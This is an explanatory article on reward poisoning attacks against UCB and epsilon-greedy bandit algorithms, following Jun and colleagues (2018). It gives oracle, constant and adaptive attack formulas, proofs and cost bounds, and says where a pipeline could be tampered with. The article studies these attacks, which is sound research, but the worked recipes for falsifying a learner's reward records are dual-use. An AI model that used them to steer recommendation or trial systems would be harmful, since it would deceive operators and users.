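# Online reward poisoning attacks that force UCB and epsilon-greedy bandits onto a target arm

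## What do UCB and epsilon-greedy do, and what can the attacker change?

In an online reward poisoning attack, an attacker intercepts the rewards sent to a learning algorithm while it runs and alters them so that the algorithm comes to prefer an option of the attacker's choosing. The algorithms attacked here solve multi-armed bandit problems, in which they repeatedly choose from a fixed set of options and see only the reward of the option they chose. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) described the first such attack on two popular bandit algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"). The attacker makes the algorithm choose an inferior option in nearly every round, while changing the rewards by a total that can be as small as order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. More work on such attacks has followed, and the 2018 paper is the earliest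 attack on multi-armed bandits that *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists.

### The bandit problem

William R. Thompson posed the bandit problem in 1933 because he was troubled by medical trials that kept allocating treatments without adapting to the evidence as it came in. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush had people play a machine with two levers, each with its own unknown payoff. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces the name to "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines because they take players' money.

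*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. The site has $K$ articles and one prominent slot. Readers arrive one at a time, the site picks an article for each, and the reader clicks or doesn't. Each article is an *arm*, each reader is a *round*, and showing an article is *pulling* its arm. The bandit algorithm that picks the articles is the *learner*. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models Yahoo's front page this way, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Its system also used information about each reader, which the plain bandit ignores.

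Every arm $i$ has a *true mean* $\mu_i$, its average reward in the long run. For an article, this is its click-through rate. The learner does not know the true means, and after each round it sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. In the stochastic version of the problem considered here, an arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) treats this idealisation as a reasonable approximation for Yahoo's readers, but in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) report that breaking news shifted the interests of MSN's readers en masse.

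Take a site with two articles: a flood report that 10% of readers would click, and a celebrity item that 5% would click. The measure of how badly the learner does is its *regret*, the expected reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm:

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I_t},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the largest true mean and $I_t$ is the arm the learner pulls in round $t$. Each time the site shows the celebrity item, its regret goes up by 0.05 clicks.

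Rewards scatter around their means, and the theory needs some limit on the scatter. The usual assumption is that rewards are *sub-Gaussian* with noise level $\sigma$, which means that for every real $\lambda$

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X-\mu)} \le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}.$$

This assumption means that large deviations are at most as likely as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any reward between 0 and 1, such as a click, satisfies it with $\sigma = 1/2$. It implies that after $N$ unpoisoned draws from an arm, the probability that the average differs from the true mean by $\eta$ or more is at most $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$.

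### Two ways to choose an arm

A learner has to *explore*, pulling arms that look worse in order to check them, as well as *exploit*, pulling the arm with the best average so far. If the site only exploits, it can get stuck on the worse article. Suppose it first tries each article on ten readers. With probability about 0.14, the flood report gets no clicks and the celebrity item gets at least one. The celebrity item's average then always stays above zero, so the site never shows the flood report again, even though it is the better article.

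Epsilon-greedy explores by coin flip. It pulls each arm once, and from then on follows the rule

$$I_t = \begin{cases} \text{an arm drawn uniformly from all } K & \text{with probability } \varepsilon_t,\\[2pt] \arg\max_i \hat\mu_i(t-1) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat\mu_i(t-1)$ is the average of the rewards that the learner has received from arm $i$ so far.

How often epsilon-greedy pulls a bad arm depends on how $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks. A standard choice is $\varepsilon_t = \min\{1, cK/t\}$ for some constant $c$. Exploration then pulls any given arm at most $c\sum_{t\le T} 1/t$ times in expectation, which is no more than $c(\log T + 1)$. With $c = 1000$ and two articles, the site explores for all of its first 2,000 readers and for roughly 12,400 of the others in the first million. Half of these readers, about 7,200, see the celebrity item. Exploitation rounds also pull a bad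 arm when it happens to have the highest average. But by round $t$ exploration has supplied on the order of $c\log t$ samples of every arm, so the chance of this mistake falls like a power of $t$, and if $c$ is large enough these mistakes add little to the total.

The exploration rate $\varepsilon_t$ is hard to set because how large it must be depends on the unknown means. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, report logarithmic regret for $\varepsilon_t = K/(d^2t)$ as long as $d$ is smaller than the difference in mean reward between the best and second-best arms. They add that performance degrades quickly when $d$ is a poor guess.

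Practitioners often keep $\varepsilon$ constant instead of shrinking it. MSN's deployment, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, ran epsilon-greedy at a constant 33%. Kuleshov and Precup point out in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) that a constant $\varepsilon$ allows only a linear bound on regret. On the two-article site, for example, a constant 33% would show the celebrity item to at least 165,000 of every million readers, however long it ran. The claim that epsilon-greedy pulls bad arms about $\log T$ times therefore applies only to the version with a decaying $\varepsilon_t$.

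UCB has no coin. It gives each arm a score, the arm's average plus a bonus for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest score. After one pull of each arm, the rule is

$$I_t = \arg\max_i\,\bigl[\hat\mu_i(t-1) + b_i(t)\bigr], \qquad b_i(t) = 3\sigma\sqrt{\log t \,/\, N_i(t-1)},$$

where $b_i(t)$ is the bonus and $N_i(t-1)$ counts the pulls of arm $i$ so far. An arm can score highly because its average is high or because the learner has barely tried it, and Slivkins notes that either is a good reason to pull it. Each pull shrinks the arm's bonus. While the learner neglects an arm, the arm's bonus creeps upward with $\log t$, so every arm eventually gets another look. The constant 3 comes from a general recipe in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey: the bonus is the deviation that a sub-Gaussian average exceeds with probability at most $t^{-4.5}$, and solving $e^{-N\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)} =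 t^{-4.5}$ for $\eta$ gives $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N}$.

The proof that UCB rarely pulls a bad arm is short. Suppose every average lies within its bonus of the true mean. Then the best arm scores at least $\mu^*$, while a bad arm $i$ scores at most $\mu_i$ plus twice its bonus. For the bad arm to win, twice its bonus must cover the whole shortfall $\mu^*-\mu_i$:

$$6\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} \ge \mu^*-\mu_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_i \le \frac{36\,\sigma^2\log t}{(\mu^*-\mu_i)^2}.$$

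Once the learner has pulled the arm more often than that, it stops choosing it. An average sometimes differs from the true mean by more than its bonus, but so rarely that, by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's argument, this adds fewer than two pulls per arm on average.

For the celebrity item, the formula gives a ceiling of $3600\log T$ showings. That is about 49,700 for the first million readers. After a hundred million readers, the ceiling is only a third higher, at about 66,300.

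A lower bound that goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985 shows that a learner which performs decently on every bandit problem must pull each bad arm on the order of $\log T$ times, so no sensible algorithm does fundamentally better than UCB. Any algorithm whose regret is at most $C\log T$ also pulls each bad arm at most order $\log T$ times, as UCB does. Each pull of arm $i$ adds $\mu^*-\mu_i$ to the regret, so the algorithm can pull that arm at most $C\log T/(\mu^*-\mu_i)$ times.

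### What the attacker changes

All of this reasoning assumes that the rewards reaching the learner are the ones the world produced. Jun and colleagues drop that assumption. They put an *attacker* between the two, who wants the learner to pull one particular suboptimal arm, the *target arm*. By convention the target is arm $K$. On the two-article site it is the celebrity item. Each round goes as follows:

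1. The learner picks an arm $I_t$.
2. The world generates a reward $r_t^0$ from that arm's distribution.
3. The attacker sees both $I_t$ and $r_t^0$, and decides on a *perturbation* $\alpha_t$.
4. The learner receives $r_t = r_t^0 - \alpha_t$ and updates its average for arm $I_t$.

Suppose the site shows the flood report and the reader clicks, so the true reward is 1. The attacker subtracts $\alpha_t = 0.8$, and the site records 0.2. A positive $\alpha_t$ makes the arm look worse, a negative one makes it look better, and $\alpha_t = 0$ leaves the reward unchanged. The learner applies its usual rule to the recorded rewards, without accounting for the attacker.

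This differs from what the bandit literature calls an *adversarial bandit*, where an opponent sets the rewards that the learner actually earns. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi compare that setting to a rigged casino. Here the attacker falsifies only the record of the rewards. The reader did click on the flood report, and regret is still calculated from the true means. If the attacker gets the celebrity item shown to nearly all of a million readers, the site loses close to 50,000 of the 100,000 clicks it could have had, while its records show the celebrity item as the better choice.

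With unlimited alterations the attacker's job would be easy, so the interesting quantity is the *attack cost*,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\alpha_t|.$$

An attack is *successful* if the learner pulls the target arm $T - o(T)$ times, in expectation or with high probability. The $o(T)$ term means that the number of pulls of other arms can grow without bound, but its share of the $T$ rounds must go to zero as $T$ grows. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) uses the same protocol and definitions of cost and success.

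One definition needs care. Textbooks measure an arm's gap from the best arm, as $\mu^*-\mu_i$. For an attacker the distance that matters is the one to the target, so in the attack literature the *gap* is

$$\Delta_i = \max\{\mu_i - \mu_K,\, 0\}.$$

With two arms, both definitions give the same number, 0.05 for the news site, but assign it to different articles. With more arms, the numbers can differ too. An arm that is already worse than the target has a gap of zero when the gap is measured against the target.

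| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $K$, $T$ | number of arms (arm $K$ is the target), number of rounds |
| $I_t$ | arm the learner pulls in round $t$ |
| $N_i(t)$ | pulls of arm $i$ up to round $t$ |
| $\mu_i$, $\mu^*$ | true mean of arm $i$, largest true mean |
| $\Delta_i$ | gap: how far $\mu_i$ exceeds $\mu_K$, or zero |
| $\sigma$ | noise level |
| $r_t^0$, $r_t$ | reward before and after the perturbation |
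| $\alpha_t$ | perturbation, $r_t^0 - r_t$ |
| $\hat\mu_i^0(t)$, $\hat\mu_i(t)$ | pre-attack and post-attack mean: average of arm $i$'s rewards up to round $t$, before and after the perturbations |
| $\beta(N)$ | confidence width: with high probability, no arm's pre-attack mean after $N$ pulls is further than this from its true mean |
| $\Delta_0$ | margin: extra distance below the target to which the attacker on UCB pushes another arm's post-attack mean |

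### What the attacker knows, and where the attack could happen

Jun and colleagues stress that the attacker does not know the true means. They consider the problem trivial for an attacker who does, since it could compute every gap. Their attacker has to estimate the gaps from the same stream of rewards that the learner is learning from. Its advantage over the learner is that it sees the rewards before the tampering as well as after. Both know $\sigma$.

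It is a strong assumption that the attacker sees the chosen arm before committing to a perturbation. In the same year, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme studied a weaker attacker, who must prepare a perturbation for every arm before the learner chooses. They also measured the size of the attack differently, counting the largest prepared perturbation in each round, whether or not the learner pulled that arm.

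An attacker might get the stronger kind of access because large systems choose arms, record rewards and learn in separate places. Jun and colleagues say someone could tamper with either the step that joins each reward to the arm that earned it or the transfer of the joined data to the module that updates the policy. Microsoft's Decision Service, the system behind the MSN deployment, has both steps. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a client library picks the article and logs the choice, while the click arrives later and separately, straight from the reader's browser. A component called the Join Service holds the choice for a set period (ten minutes at MSN), matches it with any click that has come in, and sends the pair over a message queue to an Online Learner. Anyone who controlled the Join Service or that queue would see the arm and its true reward before the learner did. This makes the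 protocol plausible for an insider or a serious intruder, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary outsider could carry out the attack, and Jun and colleagues report no real case.

They worry that an attacker could show readers from one political base news articles that reinforce or convert their opinions, or keep an important story from certain readers. Targeting groups this way requires a bandit that takes account of who the reader is, which neither of the two algorithms they attack does. They also imagine someone interfering with a clinical trial so that most patients get a favoured treatment, or so that the researchers draw the wrong conclusion about whether it beats the control. The medical case is more remote. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that clinical trials have motivated bandit research for 80 years, but they can't point to one that used a bandit algorithm.

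## Why can so small a total perturbation control nearly every pull?

Suppose the attacker on the two-article site knows both click-through rates. Each time the site shows the flood report, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from the reward, leaving the celebrity item's rewards unchanged. The flood report's recorded rewards now average 0 instead of 0.10, while the celebrity item's still average 0.05. The celebrity item therefore leads by 0.05, the same margin by which it trailed before. UCB's limit of 49,700 showings of the celebrity item in the first million readers now applies to the flood report instead. At 0.1 per showing, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of at most 4,970 to have the celebrity item shown to at least 950,000 people.

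### The oracle attack

Jun and colleagues call this the *oracle attack*, because it needs the true means, which a real attacker would almost never have. Its general form is

$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases}\Delta^{\xi}_{I_t} & \text{if } I_t \ne K,\\ 0 & \text{if } I_t = K,\end{cases} \qquad \Delta^{\xi}_i = \max\{\mu_i-\mu_K+\xi,\;0\},$$

where $\xi$ is some positive constant. Every arm better than the target loses its whole gap plus $\xi$. An arm that is already more than $\xi$ worse than the target needs no attack. Afterwards, every non-target arm averages at least $\xi$ less than the target on record.

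The learner cannot detect the swap from its own data, so it behaves as it would on an unpoisoned bandit problem with lower means. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, base their proofs on a similar equivalence and point out that the learner's regret guarantee carries over to the poisoned problem. The transfer is especially simple for the oracle attack, because subtracting a fixed number from an arm's rewards shifts its mean without changing its noise, so the learner's $\sigma$ is still correct.

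Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper states the result. If the learner's regret is $O(\log T)$, the oracle attack succeeds for any $\xi>0$, and its expected cost is

$$O\Bigl(\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i^{\xi}\,\log T\Bigr).$$

The proof applies the link between regret and pulls from the previous section to the poisoned problem. There the target is the best arm and every other arm is at least $\xi$ worse, so a regret of at most $C\log T$ on the poisoned means gives

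$$\sum_{i<K}\mathbb{E}N_i(T)\;\le\;\frac{C}{\xi}\log T, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{E}N_K(T)\;\ge\; T-\frac{C}{\xi}\log T \;=\; T-o(T).$$

The attacker changes the reward by $\Delta_i^{\xi}$ on each pull of a non-target arm $i$ and leaves the target's rewards alone. The expected total perturbation is therefore $\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i^{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}N_i(T)$, which has the order claimed.

The learner's guarantee has to hold on the poisoned problem as well as the original one, so *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) assumes logarithmic regret on every problem instance. UCB meets this assumption, but epsilon-greedy may not, because its exploration rate has to suit the gap between the arms' means, and the attack changes that gap. An exploration schedule that works for a gap of 1 may be too sparse for a poisoned gap of 0.05.

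### A better learner is cheaper to attack

The attack needs only a small total perturbation because the learner is guaranteed to have low regret. Such a learner quickly stops pulling arms that look bad, and the attacker only has to alter the rewards from those pulls.

Ma and Zhou quantify this for adversarial bandits. Their learner receives losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and their attacker raises the loss of every non-target arm to 1. If the target's own loss never exceeds $1-\rho$, each non-target pull adds at least $\rho$ to the learner's regret. A learner whose regret is at most $MT^{a}$ can therefore make at most $MT^{a}/\rho$ such pulls. The attacker changes losses only on these pulls, by at most 1 each time, so the total perturbation is also at most $MT^{a}/\rho$. A learner with a smaller exponent $a$ has a better regret guarantee, which also means that the attacker needs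 less perturbation to secure more target pulls.

If epsilon-greedy explores at a constant 33%, exploration alone gives the non-target arm a fixed share of the rounds, whatever the attacker does. The attack then can't meet the definition of success, and the total perturbation grows in proportion to $T$. Constant exploration is still a poor defense, because in the remaining rounds the learner picks whichever arm looks best in the poisoned data, and even without an attacker it spends the same share of rounds on the worse arm.

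### How much to subtract

Proposition 1 allows any positive $\xi$, but choosing a tiny one would be a mistake against UCB. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's upper bound on UCB's pulls of a bad arm becomes about $36\sigma^2\log T/\xi^2$ here, so halving $\xi$ quadruples the number of pulls whose rewards the attacker may have to perturb.

Consider an example with two arms, a gap of 1, noise level 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. With $\xi = 0.05$, the attacker subtracts 1.05 per non-target pull, and the expected total perturbation could reach about 1,390. This upper bound falls to about 101 with $\xi = 0.2$ and about 8 with $\xi = 1$, even though each perturbation at $\xi = 1$ is twice the gap.

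Larger subtractions eventually stop reducing the total perturbation, because UCB tries every arm at least once and even that first pull then requires a larger perturbation. Jun and colleagues calculate that, for an attacker who knows $T$ in advance, the best $\xi$ against a learner like UCB grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log T}$. The total perturbation is then of order $K\sqrt{\log T}$ for large $T$, which is below the $\log T$ in Proposition 1.

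### The constant attack

An attacker who doesn't know the gaps could simply pick a number $A$ and subtract it from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues call this the heuristic constant attack. Their Proposition 2 says that against a learner with $O(\log T)$ regret it succeeds if and only if

$$A>\max_i \Delta_i,$$

and that a successful attack has expected cost $O(A\log T)$.

The "if" half repeats the proof of Proposition 1, since such an $A$ puts every other arm below the target. The "only if" half is a short argument. When $A$ is smaller than the largest gap, some arm still beats the target on record, and the learner mostly pulls that arm. (At exact equality the target ties for best, and a regret bound doesn't determine how a learner divides its pulls between tied arms.)

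If the attacker guesses too low, the learner settles on a non-target arm, and the attack fails even though the attacker perturbs the reward by $A$ in nearly every round.

Jun and colleagues simulated both cases with two arms whose rewards were normally distributed, with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second arm was the target, so the gap was 1. They tried $A=1.2$ and $A=0.8$ for 10,000 rounds against both epsilon-greedy and UCB. With $A=1.2$, the number of target pulls stayed close to the number of rounds throughout. With $A=0.8$, the first arm's recorded rewards still average 0.2, compared with 0 for the target, so UCB's guarantee limits the expected number of target pulls to at most 84.

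If the rewards are clicks, the attacker doesn't need to know the largest gap, because no gap can exceed 1 and $A=1.05$ always works. But using this constant can make the total perturbation much larger. On the two-article site, the epsilon-greedy learner from the previous section shows the flood report to about 7,200 of the first million readers through exploration alone. For those showings, the oracle attacker subtracts 0.1 each time, or about 720 in total, while the constant attacker subtracts 1.05 each time, or about 7,560. When rewards have no known upper limit, an attacker who doesn't know the largest gap has no safe value of $A$ to choose.

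Liu and Shroff consider a version with a separate constant $C_i$ for each arm. They state that it succeeds if and only if each $C_i$ exceeds its arm's gap, with a total perturbation of $O(\sum_i C_i\log T)$. The "only if" is slightly too strong, because an arm already worse than the target needs no subtraction. The attacker no longer has to treat every arm as if it had the largest gap, but still has to guess an upper bound for each gap, and a loose guess makes the total perturbation larger than necessary.

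Subtracting more than necessary from each reward increases the constant attack's total perturbation against epsilon-greedy, because coin flips set the number of exploration pulls. Both papers present this excess as the attack's second weakness, but it is less clearly a weakness against UCB. If the simulated problem had a third arm with a gap of only 0.1, the oracle attack with $\xi=0.2$ would subtract 0.3 from each of that arm's rewards, and UCB might pull it up to 84 times, for a total perturbation of at most 25. The constant attack with $A=1.2$ would subtract four times as much per pull, but it would lower the arm's mean reward so far that UCB would pull it at most about three times, for a total of about 4. The $O(\cdot)$ notation doesn't show this difference because it omits constants that depend on how far the attacker has lowered each arm's rewards.

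### Lowering the others or raising the target

Adding to the target's rewards instead of altering the other arms' would favor the target just as much, but it would take more total perturbation. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target almost all the time, and the attacker would have to add to the reward on every one of those pulls.

The table compares the options for UCB on the simulated problem, with a gap of 1, noise level 0.1 and $T = 10{,}000$. The figures are bounds on expected values, calculated from UCB's guarantee.

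| Attack | Recorded mean, other arm | Recorded mean, target | Target pulls | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | about 4 at most | 0 |
| Subtract 1.2 from the other arm | −0.2 | 0 | at least 9,916 | at most 101 |
| Add 1.2 to the target | 1 | 1.2 | at least 9,916 | at least 11,899 |
| Subtract 0.8 from the other arm | 0.2 | 0 | at most 84 | at least 7,933 |

Lowering the other arm's rewards and raising the target's produce the same recorded difference of 0.2 and the same guarantee on target pulls, but raising requires over a hundred times as much total perturbation. The true ratio is probably larger. If every average equaled its mean, UCB would pull the other arm only about 19 times, and lowering its rewards would take a total perturbation of about 23. Over a million rounds, the upper bound for lowering rises to about 151, while raising requires about 1.2 million. Jun and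 colleagues likewise found in simulation that total perturbation grows logarithmically with the number of rounds for lowering and linearly for raising.

Raising the target's rewards early and then stopping doesn't reduce the total perturbation the attacker needs. The target's recorded average is its true average plus the average amount added per pull, so each unaltered reward after the attacker stops moves it back towards the true mean. To keep it level with a rival whose mean is higher by $\Delta$, the attacker must have added roughly $\Delta$ times the number of target pulls, whatever the timing. An arm whose rewards were lowered doesn't recover like this, because the learner rarely pulls it again, and the attacker can alter the new reward when it does.

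However, people who manipulate real ratings often promote the target. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon sellers who refunded customers' purchases in return for five-star reviews, and examines when promotion is the most efficient attack, measured by the number of fake records added. The attacker can only add records to the data the learner starts with, and can't change rewards while the learner runs. Each fake reward must lie in the valid range.

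Consider a target whose true mean is at the very bottom of that range. The attacker can't push any rival below it, because no rating goes lower than one star. It has to lift the target's average by some amount $\rho$, and to keep it there through $T$ rounds of genuine ratings takes about $T\rho/R$ fake top ratings, where $R$ is the width of the range. It must also give each rival enough fake bottom ratings to shrink that rival's UCB bonus to $\rho$, which takes about $9\sigma^2\log T/\rho^2$ of them. The total,

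$$\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2},$$

is smallest when the first term is twice the second. So two-thirds of the fake records go to promoting the target, and the total is of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. Zeng and colleagues prove that, to leading order, no attack in this setting can get the target chosen in every round for less.

They also tested the attack on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with a target film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked. UCB chose it in every round after deployment. Under a rival attack that only lowered the other films' ratings, within the valid range, UCB still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds. Lowering the other rewards keeps the total perturbation small only when there is room to push them below the target's. Jun and colleagues guarantee that room by letting the attacker subtract any amount.

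### Doing without the true means

Even with unlimited subtraction, the oracle attack requires knowing the gaps in mean reward between the other arms and the target, which the attacker doesn't know. Jun and colleagues ask whether an attacker without this knowledge can still guarantee success with a total perturbation that adapts to the actual gaps, as the oracle's does. Estimating the gaps from the genuine rewards is difficult because the better the attack works, the less often the learner pulls the other arms, and the fewer samples of them the attacker gets. In the simulated problem, it might see only 19 rewards from the first arm in 10,000 rounds. An estimate from so few samples can easily be too low, and an attacker who keeps subtracting too little will perturb rewards in nearly every round without making the learner prefer the target. The attacker therefore has to subtract somewhat more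 than its estimate of the gap, with an allowance large enough to cover the error but small enough to keep the total near the oracle's.

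## How does the attack on epsilon-greedy work?

The attacker can influence which arm epsilon-greedy chooses only in exploitation rounds, because exploration rounds pick an arm at random regardless of the rewards. Jun and colleagues therefore designed their attack to make the learner choose the target in every exploitation round. Whenever the learner pulls another arm, the attacker pushes that arm's post-attack mean below the target's, with an allowance for estimation error.

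### The allowance

The allowance is a multiple of the confidence width

$$\beta(N)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\log\frac{\pi^2KN^2}{3\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is a failure probability that the attacker picks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's pre-attack mean stays within $\beta(N)$ of its true mean, for every number of pulls $N$ at once.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, the earlier bound of $2e^{-N\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ on the probability that the average of $N$ genuine rewards misses the true mean by $\eta$ or more. Putting $\eta=\beta(N)$ turns the exponent into $-\log(\pi^2KN^2/3\delta)$, so the probability of a miss is at most $6\delta/(\pi^2KN^2)$. The second step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of many events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Summing over all arms and all $N$ gives

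$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2KN^2}=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2}\sum_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{N^2}=\delta,$$

because $\sum 1/N^2=\pi^2/6$.

The bound has to cover every $N$ because the number of pulls is random. A learner may abandon an arm just after a run of bad rewards, and a guarantee for one $N$ fixed in advance would not cover that moment. Covering every $N$ adds only a factor of $N^2$ inside the logarithm. With two arms, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.025$, the width is 0.334 after one pull, 0.112 after 18 and 0.020 after 997. The last width is about twice what Hoeffding's inequality would give for that $N$ alone.

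### The perturbation

Jun and colleagues assume that the learner pulls the target in the first round, so that the attacker has an average to compare the others with. (Other starting orders only complicate the notation.) From then on, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm $i$, the attacker applies the smallest perturbation that achieves

$$\hat\mu_i(t)\;\le\;\hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t)).$$

It never touches the target's rewards. Before the pull, the arm's recorded rewards add up to $N_i(t-1)\,\hat\mu_i(t-1)$. The pull adds $r_t^0-\alpha_t$ to that sum, and to meet the condition the new sum can be at most $N_i(t)$ times the right-hand side above. Solving for the perturbation gives

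$$\alpha_t=\Bigl[N_i(t-1)\,\hat\mu_i(t-1)+r_t^0-N_i(t)\bigl(\hat\mu_K(t)-2\beta(N_K(t))\bigr)\Bigr]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ means $\max\{z,0\}$. If the arm already averages far enough below the target, the attacker leaves the reward alone.

The attacker can compute this formula from the rewards it has seen, the pull counts, $\sigma$, $K$ and its chosen $\delta$. It doesn't need to know the true means or the exploration rates $\varepsilon_t$. The attack is also *anytime*, meaning the attacker doesn't need to know in advance the number of rounds $T$ the learner will run.

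Suppose there are two arms with noiseless rewards. The target always gives a reward of 0, and the other arm always gives 1. The attacker doesn't know the rewards are noiseless, so it still allows for noise with $\sigma=0.1$ and uses $\delta=0.025$. The learner pulls the target in round 1 and the other arm in round 2. After that, it pulls the target in every round except 20 and 1,000, when it explores and pulls the other arm.

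| Round | Target pulls so far | Allowance $2\beta(N_K)$ | Perturbation | Recorded reward | Recorded mean of the other arm | Total perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.668 | 1.668 | −0.668 | −0.668 | 1.668 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.225 | 0.782 | 0.218 | −0.225 | 2.449 |
| 1,000 | 997 | 0.039 | 0.669 | 0.331 | −0.039 | 3.118 |

The second and third perturbations are smaller than the gap. The learner records rewards of 0.218 and 0.331 from the other arm, more than the target ever gives, and still ranks that arm lower. This works because the first perturbation, in round 2, was large enough to allow for the uncertainty in an estimate of the target based on a single reward. As that estimate becomes more certain, the excess from round 2 covers part of the reduction needed on later pulls. If the gap were only 0.1, the first perturbation would be about 0.77, and the attacker wouldn't have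 to change the other two rewards.

### Why exploitation always picks the target

Suppose that every pre-attack mean stays within its confidence width, and that $\delta\le 1/2$, which ensures that $\beta(N)$ shrinks as $N$ grows. Jun and colleagues prove by induction that at the end of every round $t\ge K$,

$$\hat\mu_K(t)>\hat\mu_i(t)\qquad\text{for every non-target arm } i.$$

The learner's next exploitation round then has to choose the target.

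After the first $K$ rounds, the learner has pulled each arm once, and the attacker has put every non-target arm's average at least $2\beta(1)$ below the target's, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it has held up to round $t-1$. If the learner explores in round $t$ and draws a non-target arm, only that arm's average changes, and the attacker immediately puts it at least $2\beta(N_K(t))$ below the target's.

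The harder case is a pull of the target, whether by exploration or exploitation. The target's new reward is genuine, so it may be low and drag the target's average down. Take any non-target arm $i$ and let $t'$ be the last round in which the learner pulled it. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\mu_K(t)&>\mu_K-\beta(N_K(t))\\
&\ge\mu_K-\beta(N_K(t'))\\
&>\hat\mu_K(t')-2\beta(N_K(t'))\\
&\ge\hat\mu_i(t')=\hat\mu_i(t).
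\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the confidence width to bound the target's average from below, and the third uses it to bound the average from above. The second line holds because the width shrinks with more pulls, and the target has had more pulls by round $t$ than by round $t'$. The last line combines the attacker's condition at round $t'$ with the fact that an arm's average doesn't change until the arm is pulled again.

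The chain also explains the factor of 2. The target's average may be up to one width above its true mean when the attacker sets the other arm's average, and up to one width below it later. The target's average can therefore fall by almost $2\beta(N_K(t'))$, so the other arm's average must already be below the lowest value the target's could reach. Errors in the other arm's average don't matter because the attacker controls it exactly.

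Suppose the target's first reward is 0.2, although its mean is 0. An attacker without the allowance might lower the other arm's average to 0.19 and stop. After a few more genuine rewards, the target's average would probably drop below 0.19, and the learner would switch to the other arm. The attacker could then lower that arm's average again, but this would mean altering an additional reward, from a pull that exploration didn't force.

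The attacker sets the ranking of the arms directly, so the argument holds for any exploration schedule. Unlike the oracle attack's guarantee, it doesn't require the learner to have low regret on the poisoned problem.

### What the attack costs

The formula for $\alpha_t$ contains the arm's recorded total, which is the sum of its genuine rewards minus all earlier perturbations. Moving those perturbations to the other side gives the total the attacker has spent on arm $i$, at any round $t$ in which it perturbs that arm:

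$$\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s=i}\alpha_s=N_i(t)\bigl(\hat\mu_i^0(t)-\hat\mu_K(t)+2\beta(N_K(t))\bigr).$$

The individual perturbations have dropped out, and only the current averages and pull counts remain. Each average is within its confidence width of the true mean, so

$$\sum_{s\le t:\,I_s=i}\alpha_s<N_i(t)\bigl(\Delta_i+\beta(N_i(t))+3\beta(N_K(t))\bigr).$$

Both confidence terms shrink as the pulls accumulate, so the attacker ends up subtracting roughly the gap per pull without ever knowing the gap. In the example, the average perturbation per pull falls from 1.668 to 1.225 and then to 1.039.

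Jun and colleagues state this bound for every round, which is slightly too strong because the total stays constant between perturbations while $\beta(N_K)$ keeps shrinking. If the learner in the example hadn't pulled the other arm again by round 1,000, the total would still be 1.668, but the formula would give 1.39. Replacing $N_K(t)$ with the target's pull count at the last perturbation fixes the bound without changing how fast the total perturbation grows with $T$.

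It remains to count the pulls. After the first $K$ rounds, the learner pulls non-target arm $i$ only when it explores and draws that arm, which happens in round $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t/K$. So $N_i(T)$ is essentially a sum of independent coin flips, and it rarely strays far above its expected value. Write $S=\sum_{t\le T}\varepsilon_t$ for the expected number of exploration rounds. Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper says that if $\delta\le 1/2$ and $S\ge\frac{K}{e-2}\log(K/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the learner pulls the target at least

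$$\widetilde N_K=T-S-\sqrt{3S\log(K/\delta)}$$

times, and the attack cost is less than

$$\widetilde N\sum_{i<K}\Delta_i+(K-1)\,\widetilde N\bigl(\beta(\widetilde N)+3\beta(\widetilde N_K)\bigr),\qquad \widetilde N=\frac SK+\sqrt{3\,\frac SK\log\frac K\delta}.$$

One $\delta$ of the failure probability accounts for averages that fall outside their confidence widths, and the other accounts for an unlucky amount of exploration. The paper states the theorem "for any $T$", but the coin-flip part of the proof handles only one $T$ at a time.

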